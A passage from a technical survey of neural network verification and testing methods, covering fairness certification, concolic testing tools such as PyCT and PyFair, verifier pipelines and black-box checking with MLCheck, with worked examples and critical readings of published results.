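This certifies 87.5% of the range, falsifies 6.25% and leaves 6.25% undecided. The decision for x1 = 4.5 turns negative at x2 = 11/12, so 91.7% of the range is fair. The certified and falsified percentages are lower bounds, and more cuts would bring them closer to the true values.

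Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on the 25 Fairify networks and on seven new ones for COMPAS, with up to 10,000 hidden neurons. It found violations in all 32 networks, against 20 for Fairify, and never needed more than about eight minutes. These six networks show the range of results:

| Network | Input attributes | Hidden neurons | Time | Certified | Falsified | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
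| Bank, BM-6 | 16 | 18 | 0.44 s | 96.44% | 0% | 1,426 |
| German credit, GC-3 | 20 | 9 | 6.77 s | 58.44% | 0% | 25,963 |
| German credit, GC-5 | 20 | 124 | 1.24 s | 99.80% | 0% | 9 |
| Census, AC-5 | 13 | 128 | 4 min | 19.12% | 0% | 71,012 |
| Census, AC-12 | 13 | 45 | 0.91 s | 70.82% | 0% | 8,824 |
| COMPAS, compas-7 | 6 | 10,000 | 101 s | 97.59% | 2.40% | 15 |

GC-5 helps to explain why Fairify failed to find unfair inputs for some networks. It is fair for at least 99.8% of the input space, so at most 0.2% could contain unfair inputs.

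FairQuant can find discrimination in a region without counting the region as falsified, so the zeros in the "Falsified" column do not mean that discrimination is rare. Once FairQuant has cut a region 15 times, it tests up to ten random people from it. If one of them is a discriminatory instance, it stops cutting and leaves the region undecided. In AC-5, the undecided 81% therefore includes more than 71,000 regions with a known violation. Kim and colleagues chose these limits for speed and expect deeper cutting to give better percentages.

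The jump from a few hundred neurons to 10,000 in the COMPAS results probably owes a lot to the data. With only six attributes, FairQuant can divide the input space finely enough to decide every part of it. It took far longer on a census network with 13 attributes and 200 hidden neurons than on the 10,000-neuron COMPAS network, and certified only 25% of the census network's input space.

FairQuant also has a limit that more computing can't remove, because it certifies a region only if everyone in it gets the same decision. For example, a network that ignores sex and approves anyone whose income, a continuous attribute, is above a threshold is fair. But any region with the threshold in its interior contains both approvals and rejections, so FairQuant can't certify it. An exact solver working on the dual network avoids this problem because it compares the two outputs directly, and they are always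 equal. A region that FairQuant leaves undecided may therefore just contain the decision boundary.

### Exact bounds around sampled people

*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) returns to checking around individual records. It uses NNV, one of the verifiers in the yearly competition, to compute the exact set of outputs the network can reach when the protected attribute changes and the numerical attributes move by up to ε. It repeats this for 100 randomly chosen records and reports the share it proves fair. The proof for each record is exact, but the share is an estimate from a sample and guarantees nothing about people outside the 100 neighbourhoods.

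When only the protected attribute changed, Tumlin and colleagues' scores for nine networks ranged from 74% to 89%. These scores are hard to reconcile with other measurements. For the German credit networks, 23% to 26% of records failed when gender changed, whereas Ma and colleagues found that gender affected 2.6% of the records in the same dataset. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap. But the scores are also close to the networks' accuracies, about 75% for German credit, 85% for the census data and 89% for the bank data, so Tumlin and colleagues' tool may be counting some wrong predictions as unfair.

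Tumlin and colleagues also retrained three census networks by adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to infer the protected attribute from the first network's predictions and trains the first to make that difficult. All three measures of group fairness improved in all three networks, but the verified individual fairness scores generally fell. They suggest that the training left blind spots in parts of the input space with little data. A simpler explanation may be that group and individual fairness are different properties, and a network can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

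### Training a network to be fair

Removing the protected attributes and retraining the network is enough for strict individual fairness. Other methods are needed when the network must keep those inputs, when retraining is impossible, or when fairness must also cover people who differ slightly in other attributes.

CertiFair, Khedr and Shoukry's tool, adds a penalty during training. The network minimises

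(1 − λ)·error + λ·B

where B is an upper bound on how far the scores of two similar people can differ, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. Khedr and Shoukry prove that if B reaches 0, the network is fair. This is true but of little use. To make B computable, they drop the condition that the two people are similar and bound the difference between any two people at all. B can then be 0 only if everyone gets the same score.

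The real guarantees come from verifying the network after training. CertiFair splits the input space into one piece for each combination of categories and runs a sound and complete verifier on two copies of the network. The certified share is the percentage of pieces without any violation. These are the results for strict fairness, with ordinary training for comparison:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CertiFair | Certified, ordinary | Certified, CertiFair |
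|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German credit | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

The 100% result for COMPAS is a complete proof of individual fairness, which Fairify never obtained for an existing network. It lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Certifying the last few per cent can reduce accuracy sharply. In a series of German credit networks trained for a looser kind of fairness, raising the certified share from 8.64% to 95.06% lowered accuracy from 74.33% to 73%, but raising it to 100% lowered accuracy to 66.33%.

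That looser kind lets similar people differ a little in their numerical attributes. Under it, a census network reached a certified share of 100%, with an accuracy of 82.34%. The certificate is valid, but by the chain argument given earlier, such a network cannot use age or working hours to distinguish between people in the same categories, so it decides by category alone. On the law school data, the same requirement cut the share of positive decisions from 21.51% to 9.10%, and the certified share reached only 51.87%.

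### Repairing a finished network

ProF, which Ma and colleagues presented in May 2026, changes the weights of an existing network. It starts from a repair set of 100 randomly chosen training records. Most of them need no repair: in the tests with one protected attribute, between 1 and 42 of the 100 were discriminatory instances. For each record, ProF considers the neighbourhood of all similar people, meaning every value of the protected attribute and, if the user allows it, small changes to other attributes. The repair then has two steps:

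1. ProF computes bounds on the values that enter the last layer across each neighbourhood. It adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent, for 200 rounds, to make those ranges narrower. A small set of training records keeps the network accurate.
2. It leaves the earlier layers alone and looks for the smallest change to the last layer's weights and bias that puts each neighbourhood entirely on one side of the decision boundary. A 0-or-1 variable for each neighbourhood selects the side.

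The first step makes the last layer's inputs similar for similar people, but it does not prove fairness because gradient descent may stop too early. The second step, a mixed-integer program, provides the proof.

The example network shows why tight bounds matter. The neighbourhood of (4, 0) with a tolerance of 1 on x2 covers the whole input space. The interval bounds computed earlier allow both hidden neurons to reach 14 at once, so ProF would have to change both last-layer weights from −0.1 to about −0.036 to keep the output from going negative. Straight-line bounds show that the two hidden values never add up to more than 19.6, so changing the weights to −0.051 is enough. The repaired network is fair, but it approves everyone, and the larger change would have damaged it more.

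Straight-line bounds make the second step harder to solve because the unknown weights multiply unknown hidden values. Ma and colleagues remove these products with linear programming duality. The lowest value of a linear formula under linear constraints equals the highest value of a second, "dual" problem, in which the weights no longer multiply the hidden values. Gurobi, a commercial solver, can then find the weights directly.

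The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the 100 records in the repair set. If the solver finds a solution, no two people in the same neighbourhood get different decisions. In the tests, the share of repair records with discrimination in their neighbourhood fell from an average of 9.22% to 0%. The best competing method, GRFT's repair procedure, left 2.78%.

The more striking percentages in the paper are measurements on other people, and the proof does not cover them:

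| Inputs checked | Discriminatory before | Discriminatory after ProF | Relative improvement | GRFT's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full datasets | 10.56% | 0.43% | 95.93% | 71.44% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 93.16% | 72.67% |

The second row is an estimate from random samples, although Ma and colleagues describe it as the improvement on the entire input space. The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 points.

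Search tools still found violations in many of the repaired networks. On average, ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and GRFT found between 5% and 16% as many as before repair. The worst case was a census network repaired for race, in which GRFT found 74% as many. So a repair can succeed for 100 records and their neighbours, and do well on random samples, but still leave many violations that a directed search can find.

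Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim to guarantee fairness over the whole domain by starting with a fair network and keeping it fair during training. They reason that an untrained network is easier to certify than an accurate one. If every weight is 0, the network is fair because everyone gets the same output. Such a network can hardly learn, so they suggest tiny random weights, for example plus or minus 0.000045, and use a verifier such as Fairify to confirm that the starting network is fair.

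Training then has to preserve that fairness. Zhang and Sun use randomised response, a 1965 survey technique in which people sometimes answer sensitive questions at random, so that no single reply reveals the truth. They apply the idea to the protected attributes during training and use partial derivatives to prove that the updates keep the network fair.

Zhang and Sun prove that the network is fair at the start and that training preserves this fairness. They use experiments to show the accuracy of the finished networks, their fairness in practice and the speed of the method. They conclude that the network does not need to be verified after training. This conclusion assumes that the training code correctly implements the mathematics, and running a verifier on the finished network could still expose a mistake in the code.

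## Concolic testing: following one run and solving for the next

A concolic tester runs a program on one concrete input, records the conditions that determined its path, and uses a solver to find an input that would take a different path. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The method comes from ordinary software testing. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) gives the example of code that runs only if a 32-bit input x equals 10. A random x has about one chance in four billion of reaching that code. The tool runs the program on any x, records that "x = 10" was false, and uses the solver to find an x that makes it true.

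In a ReLU network, every hidden neuron is a condition of this kind. A single run determines which neurons are active, and as long as those states hold, the network's final score is a linear function of the input. A verifier has to account for every combination of states, while a concolic tester takes one combination at a time, starting with one that a real input produces.

### The loop on the example network

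Write z1 = x1 + 6·x2 and z2 = x1 − 6·x2 for the inputs to the example network's two ReLUs. At (4, 0), both equal 4, so both neurons are active, and y = 1 − 0.2·x1 while they stay active. To check this input for discrimination, the tester holds x2 at 0, lets x1 vary and asks the solver for

x1 > 0 and 1 − 0.2·x1 < 0

The solver returns a value of x1 above 5, such as 6. Running the network on (6, 0) gives −0.2, so (4, 0) and (6, 0) form a violation. If x1 has to be a whole number, the tester adds that constraint to the query, and the solver can't return a fractional value like the age code of 2.8769.

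Sometimes the first branch contains no violation. At (2, 0.5), neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is inactive and y = 0.7 − 0.1·x1. With x2 held at 0.5, neuron 2 stays inactive only up to x1 = 3, where y is still 0.4. The tester has to leave this branch by negating a condition. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, give the general rule. If a run met the conditions c1, c2, …, cm in that order, the tester creates a query for each ci:

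c1 and … and c(i−1) and not ci

So each query follows the old path up to one condition and then turns off. From (2, 0.5), four queries are enough:

| Query | Conditions on x1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 + 3 ≤ 0 | UNSAT |
| 2 | x1 + 3 > 0, x1 − 3 > 0 | SAT: x1 = 4, where y = 0.2 |
| 3 | x1 + 3 > 0, x1 − 3 ≤ 0, 0.7 − 0.1·x1 < 0 | UNSAT |
| 4 | x1 + 3 > 0, x1 − 3 > 0, 1 − 0.2·x1 < 0 | SAT: x1 = 6, where y = −0.2 |

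The run at x1 = 2 produces queries 1 to 3. Query 2 switches neuron 2 on, which leads to a path where both neurons are active. The run at x1 = 4 still gives a positive decision, but it adds query 4, which finds the violation.

### DeepConcolic and the pursuit of coverage

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the first concolic tester for neural networks, DeepConcolic. It did not ask the solver for a changed label. It chose paths to raise structural coverage, the share of a network's internal states that a test set has exercised, and looked for adversarial examples among the resulting tests. For neuron coverage, where the tests must activate every hidden neuron at least once, it worked as follows:

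1. Choose a neuron that no test has activated, and the existing test that comes closest to activating it.
2. Keep the states of all neurons in earlier layers, switch the chosen neuron on, and use linear programming to find the nearest input that fits.
3. Add this input to the test set if it is close enough to an image with a known label.
4. When the test set is finished, check whether each test gets the same label as the known image nearest to it.

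Networks of practical size have too many combinations of neuron states to cover, so Sun and colleagues chose a smaller list of targets.

Starting from one random image, DeepConcolic reached 97.60% neuron coverage on MNIST digits and 84.98% on CIFAR-10 photographs. DeepXplore, an earlier gradient-based tool, reached at most 82.68% and 83.25%. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic ran with a 12-hour limit.

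Test sets with high coverage did not always include many adversarial examples. On MNIST, 13.93% of the tests were adversarial when DeepConcolic limited the largest change to any pixel. When it limited the number of changed pixels instead, the share fell to 0.53%, although coverage was almost as high at 95.91%. The limits were generous (a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 100 pixels), but some adversarial examples needed only the smallest possible change, which was one step in an 8-bit pixel value or a single changed pixel.

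Neuron coverage can be a weak target. In the example network, the input (4, 0) activates both hidden neurons, so the tool would reach full coverage after one test and stop without finding the violation at (6, 0).

Sun and colleagues had more success with a target closer to robustness. They looked for pairs of nearby images with a high ratio of change in the network's values to change in the image. For one MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. But DeepConcolic used numerical optimisation here and did not solve for particular paths.

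### The tree and the queue in PyCT and PyFair

Huang and colleagues built the fairness tool PyFair on PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs. PyCT replaces an ordinary number with a pair containing its current value and a formula for it. In the example network, x1 becomes (4, x1), and the input to the first ReLU becomes (4, x1 + 6·x2). The code then checks whether that input is above 0. Because 4 is above 0, Python takes the true branch, and PyCT records the condition x1 + 6·x2 > 0.

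PyCT keeps these conditions as forks in a tree, where each path from the root is a run. A queue holds the queries for branches that PyCT has not yet tried. PyCT takes the query at the front and sends it to the solver. If the solver returns an input, PyCT runs the network on it, which can add forks to the tree and queries to the queue. If the solver finds that the branch is impossible, PyCT labels it "no solution".

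To test fairness, PyCT starts from one record, the seed, and lets only a protected attribute vary. It stops if a new input gets a different label from the seed, and moves to the next seed if the queue empties. PyFair runs the same loop on the dual network and lets every attribute vary. It therefore needs only one starting point, and there are three ways for the run to end:

- The two copies give different labels. This is a violation, and it is certain because PyFair has run the network on both inputs.
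- The queue empties without a violation. Under certain conditions, this proves that the network is fair.
- Time runs out, and the result is unknown.

Huang and colleagues demonstrate PyFair on a network with three hidden neurons, where it found a violation in the seventh round. After they set the protected attribute's weights to zero, the queue emptied in the twelfth round.

### When an empty queue is a proof

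With x1 between 0 and 3, every decision of the example network is positive. A concolic tester can prove this by letting both inputs vary and looking for a negative output. Starting from (2, 0), where both neurons are active and y = 0.6, the queue empties after seven queries:

| Query | Conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z1 ≤ 0 | SAT: (1, −0.5), where y = 0.6 |
| 2 | z1 > 0, z2 ≤ 0 | SAT: (1, 0.5), where y = 0.6 |
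| 3 | z1 > 0, z2 > 0, y < 0 | UNSAT |
| 4 | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | SAT: (0, 0), where y = 1 |
| 5 | z1 ≤ 0, z2 > 0, y < 0 | UNSAT |
| 6 | z1 > 0, z2 ≤ 0, y < 0 | UNSAT |
| 7 | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0, y < 0 | UNSAT |

Queries 1, 2 and 4 reach the other three combinations of neuron states. The remaining queries show that none of the four combinations allows a negative output.

Huang and colleagues make PyFair's guarantee conditional on a faithful encoding of the network in the solver's language. ReLU networks that end in a softmax qualify, because the solver only has to compare the scores, which is linear. In practice, an empty queue is a proof only if all of the following hold:

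- Every attribute that may vary is a variable in the queries. When PyCT varies only the protected attribute, an empty queue says nothing about other people's records.
- The tester records every condition that affects the result, including the final decision.
- The formulas match what the network computes.
- The solver answers every query with SAT or UNSAT. A query that times out leaves its branch open.

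When *DART*'s solver cannot handle a formula, such as the product of two unknowns, the tool replaces the formula with its current concrete value and clears a flag to record this. Godefroid and colleagues proved that if the search ends without finding a bug and no flag has been cleared, no input can trigger the error. If a flag has been cleared, this guarantee does not hold, and the tool starts again from a new random input.

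A concolic tester can easily lose a value's formula in Python. Hong and Yu (2026) explain in *ConcoLixir* that a program may pass a tracked value to an outside library, which returns a plain value with no formula attached. The tester then has no formula to negate at later conditions that depend on that value, so the queue can empty while branches remain unexplored.

Leaving out the output condition is just as damaging. Suppose the tester records only the neurons' conditions, and x1 can again go up to 8. From (4, 0), queries 1, 2 and 4 return the same three inputs as before, all with positive decisions, and the queue is empty. The tester misses (6, 0), which gets a negative decision with the same neuron states as (4, 0). Trying one input from each path is not enough, because the decision can change within a path.

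### PyCT and Fairify on the same networks

Huang and colleagues ran PyCT on the 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan had used for Fairify, with the same protected attributes. They gave it up to 1,500 random seeds per network, divided among 30 parallel processes. PyCT found violations in 23 networks and Fairify in 19. Five networks had violations that only PyCT found, and one had violations that only Fairify found. These are the networks where at least one tool failed:

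| Network | Protected attribute | PyCT | PyCT's time | Fairify, 30 minutes | Fairify, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, AC4 | Race | Found | 408 s | None found | Found |
| Census, AC7 | Race | Found | 2,697 s | None found | None found |
| Census, AC11 | Race | Found | 1,685 s | None found | None found |
| Census, AC12 | Race | Found | 470 s | None found | Found |
| Bank, BM8 | Age | Found | 2,400 s | None found | Found |
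| German credit, GC4 | Sex | None found | 52,218 s | Found | – |
| German credit, GC5 | Sex | None found | 60,809 s | None found | None found |

The last column is from Biswas and Rajan's second attempt at the networks they had not settled.

The score of 23 to 19 overstates PyCT's advantage, because Fairify had a limit of 1,800 seconds and PyCT did not. PyCT found 20 violations within that time and 22 within an hour, which matches Fairify's total after the second attempt. The last, on a bank network with 300 hidden neurons, took PyCT ten hours. The tools also ran on different machines, so their times are only roughly comparable.

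The two tools also performed somewhat different tasks. PyCT stopped at its first violation, while Fairify continued through the other regions and proved many of them fair.

### The violation that PyCT missed

GC4 is one of the smallest networks in the set, with 10 hidden neurons. Fairify settled all 201 regions of its input space, finding violations in two and none in the other 199. Only one region needed the heuristic pruning that can change a network's outputs, so at least one of the two violations was found in a network that behaves exactly like the original.

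Huang and colleagues suggest that PyCT's seeds may not have been diverse enough. That is plausible because PyCT changes only the protected attribute, so it can find a violation only if the seed is already a discriminatory instance. If one input in 100,000 were discriminatory, 1,500 random seeds would have only a 1.5% chance of including one. They also found no discrimination in GC4 in a separate test that drew 100 random records 100 times and changed the protected attribute.

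The query counts suggest another cause. PyCT made 15,000 queries for GC4, one for each hidden neuron and seed, and all came back UNSAT, so changing the person's sex never switched a neuron on or off. PyCT runs the network on a second record only when the solver returns one, so it never compared the 1,500 people with their counterparts of the other sex. PyCT spent more than 14 hours on queries, while changing the sex in each seed and running the network again would have taken seconds.

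The queue seems to have contained no condition on the decision itself. The first run produced 10 queries for GC4 and 20 for its dual network, matching the number of hidden neurons in each. When Huang and colleagues later replaced the final sigmoid with a direct comparison to the threshold, the dual network's first run produced 22 queries, one extra for each copy.

This would also explain PyFair's result on GC4. With both age and sex protected, PyFair tried 258 pairs, explored all the branches in 1,841 seconds and found no violation. But a pair that differs only in sex is still a violation when age is protected too, so Fairify's result means PyFair missed at least one. Huang and colleagues rightly call their result inconclusive.

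Among the other networks with several protected attributes, PyFair found violations in all 12 census networks and in three of the five German credit networks. The paper's tables show that it was faster than PyCT in five of the 12 census tests and slower in seven, although the paper describes it as faster in many of them.

### Violations that survive retraining

ADF and EIDIG, the gradient-based search tools, can also help to repair a network. The developer takes a random 5% of the discriminatory instances they find, gives each a new label by majority vote, and retrains the network with these added to the original data. Huang and colleagues applied PyFair to a census network before and after such retraining, with race, age and sex protected. "Sampled bias" is the share of randomly drawn records whose label changed when the protected attributes changed:

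| Network | Sampled bias | Queries | PyFair's time | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.33% | 26 | 8.5 hours | Yes |
| Retrained with ADF | 2.61% | 13 | 6.8 hours | Yes |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients updated every five steps | 1.00% | 9 | 4.4 hours | Yes |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients not updated | 1.24% | 13 | 6.1 hours | Yes |

Retraining reduced the bias by roughly 70% to 90%, but none of the networks became fair. Adding examples to the training data influences the network's behaviour near those examples but does not constrain it elsewhere. Ma and colleagues make the same criticism of data-based repairs in general, saying that they often lack guarantees and may not generalise to new inputs.

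PyFair took less time on the retrained networks than on the original. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that constraint-based methods are often better than sampling at finding subtle bias. The table does not support that, because a sampled bias of 1% means sampling had already found discriminatory instances. At that rate, a few hundred random records are almost certain to include one, and checking them takes far less than four hours. The shorter times may also be due to chance, because PyFair was run only once on each network.

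### Networks made fair by construction

To find out whether PyFair can prove fairness, Huang and colleagues needed networks that were certain to be fair. They took the five German credit networks and set all the weights leading out of the protected attribute, age, to zero. PyFair had 1,800 seconds for each dual network:

| Network | Hidden neurons in the original | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | Time | Result |
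|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC1 | 50 | 86 | 145 | 1,800 s | Unknown |
| GC2 | 100 | 37 | 175 | 1,800 s | Unknown |
| GC3 | 9 | 1,835 | 227 | 1,798 s | Certified |
| GC4 | 10 | 382 | 28 | 40 s | Certified |
| GC5 | 124 | 1 | 2 | 1,800 s | Unknown |

PyFair certified two of the five networks, one of them only two seconds before the time limit. Inspecting the zero weights would have been enough to certify all five immediately, so networks that use the protected attribute but still treat everyone fairly would probably be harder to certify. For GC5, the solver answered three queries in half an hour.

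### Why path explosion limits proof more than search

Each combination of neuron states is a separate path, and GC5's 124 neurons allow up to about 2 × 10^37 of them. A single UNSAT answer can eliminate every path that begins with the same conditions, but usually far too many remain to try one by one. Ordinary software has the same problem. Godefroid acknowledges in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that running every feasible path does not scale to large, realistic programs.

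The number of paths grows quickly with the number of inputs that can vary. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, varying a single input switches each neuron at most once, so there are at most 101 paths. When two inputs vary, each neuron switches along a line in a plane, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, each corresponding to a path. More inputs and layers add many more paths. PyCT's queue for one seed is therefore much easier to empty than PyFair's queue for the whole input space.

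A search can succeed after exploring only a tiny fraction of the paths. On a census network with 128 hidden neurons, PyCT found a violation from its first seed after 80 queries. A proof of fairness would have had to account for all the paths, whatever order it took them in.

The order in which a search tries branches can greatly affect how long it takes. Hong and colleagues extended PyCT to image networks, including small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They let PyCT change one number in each image and estimated how much each neuron influences the prediction, so that it could try the most promising branches first while avoiding very long paths. On a two-layer Transformer, this cut the median time per image to 230 seconds, from 468 when queries were taken in order of arrival. The number of images whose label PyCT could change rose only from 56 to 60 out of 100.

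Across five networks, the largest with 15 million parameters, PyCT changed the label in 300 of 500 cases within 15 minutes each. A search that used only the networks' outputs changed it in 75. Setting the single number that PyCT was allowed to change to random values worked in 1% to 5% of cases. Trying every value would have been a stronger baseline, since a number in an 8-bit image has only 256 possible values.

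The other 200 cases are not evidence of robustness. PyCT handles the exponentials in a Transformer by replacing their arguments with the values from the current run, so its formulas only approximate the network. Running the original network on each new input catches any false alarms caused by this approximation, but no similar check catches the violations it causes PyCT to miss.

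## Running search and proof together, and checking each against the other

Most verifiers begin by searching for a violation. If they find one, the answer is SAT and no proof is needed. Otherwise, they compute bounds, usually starting with those that require the least computation.

### The usual order inside one tool

NNV, one of the tools in the yearly competition, works in this way. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, its developers describe the following steps:

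1. Run the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. Any violation ends the run with SAT.
2. Compute a loose outer estimate of the outputs the network can reach. If the estimate contains no violation, the answer is UNSAT.
3. Otherwise, compute a tighter estimate, using zonotopes as a first filter.
4. Where possible, compute the exact set of reachable outputs. Stop when this settles the question or time runs out.

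The developers adjust the starting point to each benchmark, so NNV may go straight to exact analysis on a small network. For some large networks, it instead uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The example network with x1 between 0 and 3 would require every step of this sequence. Sampling finds no violation, the earlier bounds of −0.8 and −0.08 are both too loose, and only exact analysis completes the proof.

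NNV gave 1,101 correct answers in the regular track in 2025, of which 354 were SAT. Sampling can only return SAT, so it settled at most 32% of these problems. The search was also weak, because α,β-CROWN found 1,082 violations in the same track even though NNV entered 15 of the 16 benchmarks. A fixed number of samples will rarely hit a small violating region when an image has thousands of inputs, so many verifiers start with a gradient attack instead.

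SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, has so few stages that the contribution of each can be measured more cleanly. Ladner and colleagues report that on the sentence classification benchmark, its PGD attack settled 61% of the 1,080 problems and straight-line bounds without splitting settled another 15%, leaving 24% for stronger methods. These shares vary a lot between benchmarks, and an initial attack is wasted effort on the vision transformers, where no violations are known.

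The time saved depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose a search takes 2 seconds, and without it the verifier would spend 100 seconds on each problem that has a violation. The search adds 2 seconds to every problem, so it saves time overall if it succeeds on more than 2% of problems. This threshold is low, and there is even less reason to skip the search in the competition, which gives no bonus for speed.

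### What a failed proof and a failed search are good for

When a bound is too loose to prove a property, the calculation usually identifies the input where the bound is worst. The tool can run the real network on that input and stop searching if the output breaks the property. For example, with x1 between 0 and 8, straight-line bounds on the example network are lowest at x1 = 8. Running the network on (8, 0) gives −0.6, which violates the property.

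If the network behaves correctly on that input, the false alarm still shows which part of the approximation to improve. This is the refinement loop described earlier, known as counterexample-guided refinement. Take x1 between 0 and 3 again, with the straight-line upper bound h ≤ 0.6·z + 3.6 for both neurons. The lowest bound is −0.08, and every input with x1 = 3 ties for it, so suppose the solver returns (3, 1). The real output there is 0.1. Neuron 1 has the value 9 in both the approximation and the real network. Neuron 2 has the value 1.8 in the approximation but 0 in the network, so the tool splits on neuron 2 and continues:

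| Case | Lowest bound on y | Input tried | Real output | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | −0.08 | (3, 1) | 0.1 | Split neuron 2 |
| Neuron 2 inactive | 0.1 | – | – | Proved |
| Neuron 2 active | −0.08 | (3, −1) | 0.1 | Split neuron 1 |
| Neuron 2 active, neuron 1 inactive | 0.1 | – | – | Proved |
| Both active | 0.4 | – | – | Proved |

Splitting can also help a search that has no gradient to follow, such as the earlier one that got stuck at x2 = 0 with x1 fixed at 5. Straight-line bounds over the whole range of x2 don't help, because they give −0.1 everywhere. But if the tool splits on neuron 1, the output in the inactive case is 0.5 + 0.6·x2, which is lowest at x2 = −1. Running the network there gives −0.1, a violation.

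A proof that fails for the whole region often succeeds for part of it, and the tool can discard that part. The bound computed earlier for x1 between 0 and 8 was y ≥ 0.16 − 0.14·x1. The bound is negative only when x1 is above about 1.14, so any negative decision must lie there, and the tool can recompute tighter bounds for that smaller range. CORA, one of the competition's zonotope tools, repeatedly encloses the possible violations in this way. The developers of α,β-CROWN added a similar step in 2025 and report that it can more than halve both problem size and running time when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

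A search that finds no counterexample still helps show how much there is to gain from more work. The true minimum lies between the lowest bound the verifier has proved and the lowest output the search found, so neither can improve by more than the gap between them. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) divide this gap by the absolute value of the lowest sampled output. For the example network with x1 up to 3 and interval bounds, this gives (0.1 + 0.8)/0.1 = 9. For 16 problems in an older handwritten-digit benchmark, it was at least 200,000. Troxell and colleagues take this to mean that loose bounds were the main obstacle there, so a developer should try better bounds before a better search.

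A tool can also use the search result to decide where to split next, starting with the piece where the search came closest to a violation. Some evidence suggests that splitting and searching work better together. *SoundnessBench*, the benchmark with deliberately hidden violations, includes 11 violations in networks with sigmoid neurons. α,β-CROWN found none of them when it split neurons and four when it split inputs. The initial attack had the same chance of finding them in both settings, so the difference probably comes from searching again in smaller regions.

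Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, point out that the fairness verifiers DeepGemini and FairQuant both use a counterexample-guided refinement loop. They adapted the loop to work with any type of model and found that it scaled poorly because it needs so many rounds. They could avoid the loop for models made of decision trees, because such a model divides its inputs into a finite number of boxes and gives every input in a box the same output. A solver can therefore search directly for pairs of boxes that contain a violation. A ReLU network has no such boxes, because its output varies within each combination of neuron states.

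### MLCheck and the verified stand-in

All of this assumes that the tool can read the network's weights. An auditor who can only send inputs to a model and see the answers has nothing to compute bounds on. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCHECK*, got round this by verifying a simpler copy of the model. Their tool works as follows:

1. Send random inputs to the model and record its answers.
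2. Train a stand-in on these answers, either a decision tree or a small neural network.
3. Translate the stand-in and the negated property into constraints, and have the SMT solver Z3 look for violations.
4. Run each violation on the real model, and keep those that are genuine.
5. Add the false ones to the training data with the real model's answers, retrain the stand-in and return to step 3.

Suppose an auditor cannot see inside the example network and queries it at x2 = 0 with x1 = 0, 4 and 8. The answers are positive, positive and negative. A decision tree trained on these answers might put the threshold at x1 = 6, halfway between 4 and 8, and classify 6 itself as positive. Z3 could then return the pair (6, 0) and (7, 0), which the tree classifies differently. The real network classifies both as negative, so the pair is a false alarm. Adding (6, 0) to the training data as a negative example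 moves the threshold to 5. Z3 might now return (5, 0) and (6, 0). The real network's outputs are 0 and −0.2, which give different decisions, so this violation is genuine.

The method can find violations, but it cannot prove that the real model is fair. Even if Z3 proves that the stand-in is fair, the real model may be unfair in some way the stand-in did not learn. Sharma and colleagues round the weights of their neural stand-ins to three decimal places so that Z3 can solve the constraints faster. The rounding cannot produce a false report, because the method checks every violation on the real model before reporting it.

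They tested MLCheck for gender discrimination on census and German credit data, with six kinds of classifier for each dataset. None of the classifiers was a neural network, so these results give little evidence of how well the method would work on one. The table shows the average number of violations over 20 runs on the credit data. SG is a rival search tool based on symbolic execution, and the last two classifiers were trained with methods designed to prevent discrimination.

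| Classifier | MLCheck, tree stand-in | MLCheck, neural stand-in | SG | AEQUITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 144.7 | 78.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Decision tree | 396.2 | 17.8 | 239.3 | 18.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 3.0 | 39.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 154.6 | 69.4 | 251.4 | 10.2 |
| Fairness-aware 1 | 0 | 19.9 | Could not run | Could not run |
| Fairness-aware 2 | 120.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

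With the better of its two stand-ins, MLCheck found the most violations in ten of the twelve tests across both datasets. The paper's text mentions only one exception, but its tables contain two. In two of those ten tests, MLCheck had no competitor because the other tools could not run. Some of its other leads are small. On the census data, for example, it found 166 violations in a random forest, while AEQUITAS found 158. According to the paper, the margins of error are the standard deviation divided by the number of runs. The correct divisor is the square root of that number, so the true margins may be about 4.5 times as wide as those in the paper.

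The choice of stand-in greatly affects the results. Each of the two found no cases in one of the fairness-aware credit models where the other found many, so an auditor would benefit from running both.

Sharma and colleagues tested neural networks for a different property. To a set of handwritten digits, they added images with a trigger, a fixed pattern of pixels in one corner, and trained the networks to give all of these images the same target label. The property requires every image with the trigger to get that label, so any that gets another label is a violation. When the stand-in was a neural network, MLCheck found a violation in every run for all 32 combinations of network, trigger, target label and training set. When it was a decision tree, MLCheck almost never found one, presumably because a small tree imitates an image network poorly.

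### Using exact answers to grade a search

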